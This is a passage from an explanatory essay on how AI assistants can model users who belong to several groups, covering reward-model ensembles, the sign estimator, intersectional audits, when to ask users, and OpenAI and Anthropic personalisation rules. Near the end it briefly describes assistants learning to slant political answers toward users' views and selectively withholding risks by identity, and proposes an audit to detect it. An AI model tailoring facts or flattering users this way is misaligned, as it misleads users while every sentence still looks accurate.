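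The number of axes matters too. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that the single axis mostly reflects left-right politics. On held-out ratings from a later dataset, adding a second axis reduced prediction error by 6%, while a third reduced it by only a further 0.3%. They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, such as public health agencies. Active raters appear to form two camps on the political axis but spread continuously along the second.

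A note can have support from both left and right but divide people who trust institutions from people who don't. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely split raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on this second axis and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding the second axis to the model wouldn't be enough to get more of the divisive notes published, because their iₙ was low in both versions of the model. X would have to decide whether a note needs support across both divides, which is stricter than the current rule, or across either one, which is looser.

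Smaller communities face the separate problem of having too few raters. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty on iₙ has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. A note whose real ratings would otherwise support an iₙ of 0.5 therefore needs about 36 of them to reach 0.40. The median note gets 37 ratings, but the median Greek note gets 19. X publishes 7.8% of Greek notes and 10.9% of all notes. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, so the shortfall seems to come mainly from the lack of raters.

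Research has found that published notes reduce resharing of the posts they correct, but in simulations, small coordinated groups manipulated which notes appeared.

### Pairwise calibrated ensembles

A designer can also represent disagreement without placing people in groups or on an axis. In their 2025 paper on pairwise calibration, Halpern and colleagues train several reward models whose disagreements match those of the population. If 70% of people prefer a frank reply to a gentle one, then reward models with 70% of the total weight should score the frank reply higher. For a pair of replies a and b, the ensemble's predicted share is

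p̂(a over b) = Σⱼ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(a) > rⱼ(b)]

where αⱼ is the weight of reward model j, and the bracketed term is 1 if that model scores a higher and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the average squared difference between p̂ and the actual share of people who prefer a. It needs several people's judgments of each pair, but no record of who made them.

Halpern and colleagues prove that some ensemble of about 1/ε models can bring this error down to ε, however large the population is. In practice, they build an ensemble by adding reward models one at a time, training each to correct the remaining errors. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single reward that always favors the majority's choice could. This comparison is lenient because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70–30 split. The ensemble's advantage over a Bradley-Terry model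 is that a developer can train a different assistant on each of its reward models.

But an ensemble can match the population's split on every pair of replies without matching people's favourites. Suppose half the population ranks the frank reply first, the hedged reply second and the gentle reply last, and the other half has the reverse order. Every pair splits 50–50. An ensemble containing all six possible rankings in equal shares is perfectly calibrated, yet a third of its members put the hedged reply first, which nobody in the population does.

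The developer must also decide how to use the ensemble. If 70% of users want frank replies and the system picks a reward model at random for each request, only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of replies will suit the user, compared with 70% if it is always frank. Showing several replies or letting users choose avoids this loss. Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, with a limited reduction in calibration. This could exclude harmful views, but it could also exclude a harmless minority, depending on where the developer sets the cutoff.

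### The sign estimator

The sign estimator by Aouad and colleagues is designed to find the reply with the highest average score across the population. Standard training can miss that reply because it gives less weight to strong preferences. Under simplifying assumptions, standard training weights each user's preferences by the average of p(1 − p), where p is the user's chance of picking the first reply. This value is 0.25 for a user equally likely to pick either reply and about 0.02 for one who picks the same side 98% of the time.

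The sign estimator instead fits scores that correctly predict the direction of as many choices as possible, ignoring the predicted margin. This works if users' scores are spread symmetrically around the average. In the city and countryside example, city people prefer X by 5 and rural people prefer Y by 3, which is symmetric around an average lead of 1 for X. The sign estimator would correctly pick X, leaving the rural half with a score of 2.

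The sign estimator can fail when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. Suppose 70% of people prefer a reply by 1 point and 30% oppose it by 10. The average is −2.3, so the reply should lose, but it wins about 51% of choices. The sign estimator follows the majority of choices, so it would favour the reply. Standard training makes the same mistake, and Aouad and colleagues use a similar case to criticise it.

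In a test on 200 simulated people based on real interviews, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63° with standard training to 41°. A perfect match would be 0°. The hard clustering procedure by Chakraborty and colleagues also beat standard training when it used two groups, but it did worse with three or five groups than with two. The sign estimator beat all three versions without knowing who had made each choice.

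### Testing a model in every group

Even if training uses no groups, a developer may need them to find out whom the resulting model serves badly. The same applies to the language models that increasingly replace human annotators, because these models' judgments can shape what an assistant learns. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether such a replacement is justified. The test repeatedly draws three human ratings of each item, swaps one for the model's rating, and measures how well the three ratings agree. The model passes if the test can rule out, at the 5% significance level, that the swap increases disagreement by 10% or more.

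Omar and colleagues applied the test to a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations. When they drew ratings from everyone, four models passed: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma-3-12B. They then repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, and only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna also failed in two other groups.

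These failures were narrow, and some could be chance. A model with a 95% chance of passing each of 13 independent tests would pass them all only 51% of the time. In eight of the groups, agreement among raters was also below the minimum Omar and colleagues recommend for using the test. But Latinx raters agreed with one another more than any other group did, so low agreement doesn't explain why three models failed for that group.

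The pooled test could miss the problem because Latinx raters made up only 22 of the 123 people. Testing one trait at a time can also hide problems, as grouping by age hid the rural people in the first example. A model could pass among women, among young people and among Latinx raters but still fail among young Latinx women. This dataset has too few raters to check many such combinations.

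## How should an assistant treat a user who belongs to several groups?

An assistant that knows a user belongs to several groups has to combine what it infers from each. Adding or averaging the groups' effects can miss needs that arise only from a combination of groups. Suppose four people ask for a meal plan during Ramadan. The table shows how much each would prefer a plan that explains how to adjust insulin during a daytime fast over one that doesn't.

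| | Doesn't take insulin | Takes insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Not fasting | −1 | −1 |
| Fasting | −1 | +3 |

Taking insulin without fasting doesn't change a person's score, and neither does fasting without taking insulin. Adding the two effects therefore predicts −1 for someone who does both, as does averaging the scores of the two people who each do only one, but the true score is +3. Effects are additive when their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects, and any departure from that sum (4 points here) is an interaction. A mixed membership model with one prototype for fasting and another for insulin would miss this interaction, however accurate its weights were.

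### Intersectionality

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989 to describe how the law overlooked combinations of race and sex. One of her cases was a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so they lost their jobs when it later laid off its newest workers first. The court considered sex and race separately, and found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women before 1964, all of them white. Crenshaw argued that Black women's experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism".

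*A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines* (Turcios, Smith and colleagues, 2025) traces intersectionality to other Black feminists too. The Combahee River Collective described the major systems of oppression as interlocking, and the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins extended the analysis to sexuality and nation. Turcios and colleagues object that researchers often reduce intersectionality to combinations of labels and leave out power and social justice.

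Suppose a woman asks for cautious advice on negotiating her salary because employers have punished her for bargaining. An assistant that learns "prefers cautious advice" has mistaken her response to how others treat her for her own taste. Adding a term for her exact combination of groups would improve the assistant's predictions of her choices but wouldn't correct this mistake.

### Testing for interactions

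To find an interaction, an auditor has to know what to predict from the separate labels. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) points out that many audits of language models skip this step. Auditors usually count a combination of labels as intersectional if a model's ratings for it are further from some reference than its ratings for either label alone.

In one example, a model rates how anxious and depressed a described person is, with a Hindu man as the baseline. The label "woman" adds 3 points of anxiety, and "Muslim" adds 4 points of depression. The table shows three possible results for a Muslim woman, two of which include an interaction of 1.5 points. Distances from the baseline follow Pythagoras' theorem, so a change of 3 points in anxiety and 4 in depression is a distance of 5.

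| Result for a Muslim woman | Anxiety | Depression | Distance from a Hindu man | Distance from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two effects simply add | +3.0 | +4.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Interaction in the same direction as the sum | +3.9 | +5.2 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Interaction at a right angle to the sum | +1.8 | +4.9 | 5.2 | 1.5 |

The usual criterion flags all three rows because every distance from the Hindu man is more than 4. But the first row contains no interaction. The criterion can also miss real interactions. If "Muslim" lowered anxiety by 4 points instead, the two labels' effects would nearly cancel. A Muslim woman could then be 1.5 points from the sum of those effects and still be closer to the Hindu man than a Muslim man is.

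Rahul and colleagues use the distance in the last column. Their test, called ADDIS, has four steps:

1. Fit a regression in which every label has its own effect and no labels interact.
2. Measure how far the average ratings for each combination are from the regression's prediction.
3. Create 2,000 artificial datasets by randomly flipping the sign of whatever the regression fails to explain about each persona. This keeps the labels' separate effects but cancels any interactions.
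4. Flag a combination only if its distance, adjusted for the number of personas, exceeds the largest distance in 95% of the artificial datasets.

The researchers first tested both approaches on data they had built without interactions. The usual criterion falsely flagged an average of 66 combinations per dataset, while ADDIS flagged 0.09. When the researchers added interactions of a known size, ADDIS found 84% of them, while the usual criterion, even when given the same artificial datasets for comparison, found 32%.

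They then had 13 open models rate the personality and mood of 10,000 invented Indian personas. Each persona had a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, social class, caste and religion. Out of 738 pairs of labels, ADDIS flagged an average of 22 per model (3.0%), and the usual criterion flagged 52 (7.1%). Only about nine pairs per model were flagged by both.

A third of ADDIS's flags involved gender identity combined with sexual orientation. For example, models typically rated queer transgender personas as more outgoing and less anxious than the two labels predicted, though the difference in anxiety was only 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 21. Only about half of all flagged pairs reappeared when the researchers drew new personas. The main test had too few personas to measure caste well, but when the researchers changed only caste and class, they found a clear interaction between the two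 in 12 of the 13 models.

These figures measure what models assume about invented people, not how often real people's values interact. They suggest that a model's impression of someone with two labels is usually close to the sum of its impressions of each label. Where real needs interact, as with fasting and insulin, an assistant that relies on such impressions may miss what the user needs.

Measuring how group labels interact in real people's values takes a lot of data. If researchers divide people into four equal groups by two labels, the estimated interaction is twice as uncertain as the estimated effect of either label, so matching its precision takes four times as many people. Detecting an interaction half the size of a label's effect takes 16 times as many. There are also many possible interactions, since ten attributes with five possible values each produce 1,125 pairs and 15,000 triples.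 An assistant can't learn most of these from data, so it has to learn about unusual needs from the user.

### How many labels a model should use

Giving a model more labels for a user can make its predictions worse. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, asked five small open models how a person with certain attributes would rate a text, and compared the answers with ratings from real people with those attributes. They tried every combination of the available attributes on five tasks. For ratings, they measured agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

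Labels helped models most when they judged whether a comment was toxic. Four of the five models did best with one to three labels, and none did best with all eight. Mistral's agreement rose from 0.276 with no labels to 0.323 with two, political affiliation and whether the rater was LGBTQ. On politeness, four models did best with no labels. Adding race reduced Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252 and DeepSeek's from 0.244 to 0.101.

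The comparison is somewhat biased against the full set of labels. Eight attributes can form 56 different sets of three but only one set of eight, and the best of 56 attempts will tend to beat a single attempt by luck. But luck doesn't explain the whole pattern. There are 70 sets of four attributes, so by chance alone the best set of four would tend to beat the best set of three, yet no model's toxicity results peaked at four. A few results were better with longer lists. On emotion identification, Llama improved only with certain sets of four or five attributes, and only from 56.0% to 57.2%.

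A designer can't simply choose the attributes that affect people's ratings most. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much an attribute influenced human ratings and how much it helped a model.

In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the preferences of Reddit communities, then used it to predict individuals' survey answers in ten subject areas. Religion was especially informative on citizenship, and social status on the role of government, but a profile that combined all the identities was the most accurate in all ten areas.

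The results may differ because Lin and Wei's model had been trained on group preferences, while Kamruzzaman and colleagues only prompted theirs. Survey opinions may also depend more on identity than judgments of politeness do. A designer has to test which labels help for each model and task. Few people would guess that religion is so informative about citizenship, so handwritten rules would probably omit links like this.

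### Users with unusual combinations

Models have had particular trouble with people whose traits don't usually go together. In 2024, Andy Liu, Mona Diab and Daniel Fried asked language models to write statements from the point of view of various personas. Some personas combined traits that were less likely to occur together in survey data, such as a political liberal who wants higher military spending. The models were 9.7% less steerable towards these personas than towards typical ones. They sometimes wrote the opinion typical of the persona's group, even though the prompt specified the opposite.

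Newer models follow instructions much better than those older models did, but more recent tests suggest that models handle less common cases worse. Lin and Wei gave 17 models a description of a Reddit community and asked which of about four replies its members preferred. The best model was right 40% of the time, and accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers. Neither this test nor the one by Rahul and colleagues repeats the 2024 experiment, so they don't show how well current leading models would do on it.

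Unusual combinations of traits are also very common. Suppose 80% of a group's members are typical on each of ten independent traits. Only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, will be typical on all ten. An assistant that handles only typical members well will make mistakes with nearly everyone at some point.

### Six ways to respond

Suppose a Catholic pharmacist asks an assistant to draft a letter to her manager about prescriptions for emergency contraception. Her faith may give her a reason to ask to be excused from filling them, and her profession gives her a reason to make sure patients get their medicine. The assistant has at least six options.

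| Policy | What the pharmacist gets | When the policy works well |
|---|---|---|
| Use the strongest group | A request to be excused, if the system gives her faith the larger weight | One group clearly settles the question |
| Blend the groups | A vague letter that half asks to be excused | The options differ by degree, as with frankness or length |
| Weight groups by topic | Either letter, depending on whether the system classes the request as religion or work | The request clearly belongs to one topic |
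| Offer several answers | Two short drafts | There are few options and each is quick to read |
| Ask | A question about what she wants the letter to request | A wrong guess would be costly |
| Use her own description | A letter based on what she has written about balancing faith and work | She has described her priorities and they are still current |

Under the first three policies, the assistant uses her groups to guess what she wants. More accurate membership weights would help only a little, because even an exact 50–50 split between Catholic and pharmacist preferences wouldn't show what she wants to write. She may already have settled the conflict. Many Catholic pharmacists fill these prescriptions, and some people with no religion object to them.

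Blending works when a compromise is almost as good as either option. Suppose the two options are at 0 and 1 on a scale, the loss from an error is the square of its size, and there is a 60% chance that the user wants 0. Choosing 0 has an expected loss of 0.40, while choosing 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Reply length could work this way, with 0 as a short reply and 1 as a long one. But the pharmacist can't send a letter that partly asks to be excused, so a blend may serve her worse than a wrong guess would.

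If a user has written a description of herself, it is the best guide. For example, "I'm Catholic, but at work I follow my professional guidelines" explains how two memberships interact, which a list of labels would not. However, she may have changed her mind since writing it, or been thinking of other situations. People's ratings of how important each group is to them also vary from moment to moment, so the assistant should treat a general description as a starting point.

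### When to ask

The choice between guessing and asking depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much a question would bother the user. Let a wrong guess cost 1, a question cost c, and the probability of a wrong guess be p. If the answer always settles the matter, guessing has an expected cost of p and asking costs c, so the assistant should

ask when p > c

Suppose c is 0.15, meaning that a wrong guess is about seven times as bad as asking a question. If the evidence favours one option by 60 to 40, the best guess will be wrong 40% of the time. That is more than 15%, so the assistant should ask. If the split is 90 to 10, the best guess will be wrong only 10% of the time, so the assistant should guess.

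The losses vary between requests. If a wrong guess has a loss of 5 instead of 1, perhaps because it could affect someone's health, the assistant should ask when p is above 0.15/5, or 3%. Offering two drafts is a third option. If the extra reading has a loss of 0.05, which seems reasonable for a two-sentence message, two drafts are better than either a question or a 90–10 guess. For a ten-page report, a question is almost certainly better than two drafts.

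Some questions don't settle the matter. If the assistant would still be wrong 10% of the time after hearing the answer, asking reduces the chance of error by p − 0.10, so it is worthwhile only when p is above 0.25. "Should I answer you as a Catholic or as a pharmacist?" is likely to have this problem, because it asks the user to choose an identity without revealing what she wants in the letter. "Do you want to ask to be excused from filling these prescriptions?" is much more useful, and it doesn't require the assistant to mention her religion.

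Asking the user can be more worthwhile if her answer also applies to later requests. Suppose the same 90–10 uncertainty affects ten requests. If she would notice and correct a wrong guess the first time, guessing has an expected loss of only 0.10. If she wouldn't notice, the expected loss is 10 × 0.10 = 1, and the assistant should ask at the start. An assistant that silently leaves certain foods off a user's menus, for example, could repeat its mistake for months. Stating the assumption, as in "I've left out pork; tell me if you'd like it included", makes the mistake easy to correct and is less of a burden than a question.

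If the 60–40 split expresses uncertainty about the user's group, one answer from her can settle all similar requests. If it expresses a real mix of preferences, her answer settles only the current request, and the assistant should record the situation along with the answer so that it can learn when she wants each option.

The rule also needs accurate probabilities. A system that estimates a 10% chance of error when the true figure is 25% won't ask a question it should have asked. People may tolerate questions better than designers expect, since participants in the PRISM-X experiment found being asked more acceptable than being profiled. But c rises with every question, and an assistant that asks five before drafting a short letter has probably burdened the user more than a wrong guess would have.

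### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its GPT models to behave, and revised it on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

OpenAI's revised Model Spec includes a section on using context, such as memories of earlier conversations. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI wants GPT to carry over users' preferences and corrections so that they don't have to repeat themselves. GPT should also keep what a user has said separate from what GPT has inferred. By this standard, a membership weight that a system estimates from a user's choices is an inference, even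 if it is accurate, unlike her statement "I'm a vegetarian."

In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI wants GPT to ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding, because placing the order would ignore the earlier request and refusing would give it too much weight. This matches the rule above, since the user's two requests conflict and asking takes little time.

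In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises many of the Model Spec's new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The cake example has this weakness to some degree, because the user has stated both wishes. The pharmacist has not stated either of hers, so the assistant has to decide whether her group memberships are evidence of a conflict at all.

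In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as the user's decision. The same applies to predictions based on a user's groups. The assistant may mention that the pharmacist could ask to be excused, but it shouldn't write the letter as though she had chosen to.

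OpenAI also addresses conflicts between a request and a user's longer-term goals. 日本時事新聞 reports that if someone who wants to learn a skill asks GPT to do the work for them, GPT should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the task and working on it together. It shouldn't give an unwanted lecture. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

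Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly tells Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to consider the goals behind them, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It also tells Claude not to make assumptions about a user's age from inconclusive evidence. Although Mowshowitz sees a growing contrast between the two documents, with OpenAI relying more on rules of action and Anthropic on character, their practical advice for a user who belongs to several groups is much the same.

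Settings give users more direct control. ChatGPT has let people write standing instructions since 2023 and delete individual saved memories since 2024. In 2025, OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to draw on all of a user's past chats, but it didn't provide a complete list of the information ChatGPT had taken from them. Claude's memory feature, also introduced in 2025, keeps a written summary that users can read and edit. An editable summary especially suits people who belong to several groups, because they can describe how their groups fit together instead of just correcting each label.

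### Facts and political questions

An assistant can adapt its examples, level of detail and order of points to a user's background, but it shouldn't change the facts. For instance, many Catholics care whether emergency contraception can stop a fertilised egg from implanting. The label of one such pill, Plan B One-Step, used to say that it might, but the US Food and Drug Administration removed that statement in 2022 because the evidence didn't support it. The assistant has a good reason to mention this to a pharmacist who raises a religious objection, but it should give the same answer to anyone who asks how the pill works.

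OpenAI applies a similar limit to opinions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that users and developers can ask GPT to take a particular perspective, but GPT shouldn't take one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. A conservative user can therefore ask for the best conservative case for a tax cut. If she asks only whether the tax cut worked, she should get the same balanced assessment as a liberal user. Anthropic also wants Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions by default.

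The previous year's edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), includes a broader commitment that personalisation in products such as ChatGPT must never override any principle above the "guideline" level, the lowest of the Spec's five levels of authority. Mowshowitz reports that this commitment is unchanged. Guidelines are defaults that context alone can change, such as avoiding swearing unless the user asks for a realistic pirate. In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI also commits not to use system messages, the instructions it adds to conversations itself, to make ChatGPT less objective.

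There are good reasons to be stricter about tailoring answers to a user's groups in politics than in style, even though party predicts political opinions better than any other label. A user can see that a reply is too blunt and complain, but she may not notice that anything is missing from a slanted account of a tax cut, particularly if it agrees with what she already believes. She also can't see the different account her neighbour received. And a system trained on users' choices may learn to slant its answers, because some people pick the reply that agrees with them.

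The strongest objection to giving every user the same answer is that no presentation is perfectly neutral. An assistant has to choose which facts to include, and a selection that seems balanced to its developer may seem slanted to others. But a developer can publish a common standard for critics from every side to examine, and they would have no such standard if each user got a different slant.

An assistant can also mislead users by choosing which true statements to tell them based on their identity. For example, it might tell religious users only about a medicine's risks and other users only about its benefits, and every sentence might still pass a fact check. An auditor could detect this with the method that Rahul and colleagues used for caste and class. The auditor would send the same question four times: with the original user description, with a different religion, with a different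 profession, and with both changed. Differences in tone or examples may be harmless, but mentioning a risk in only some of the replies needs a justification other than the user's identity.
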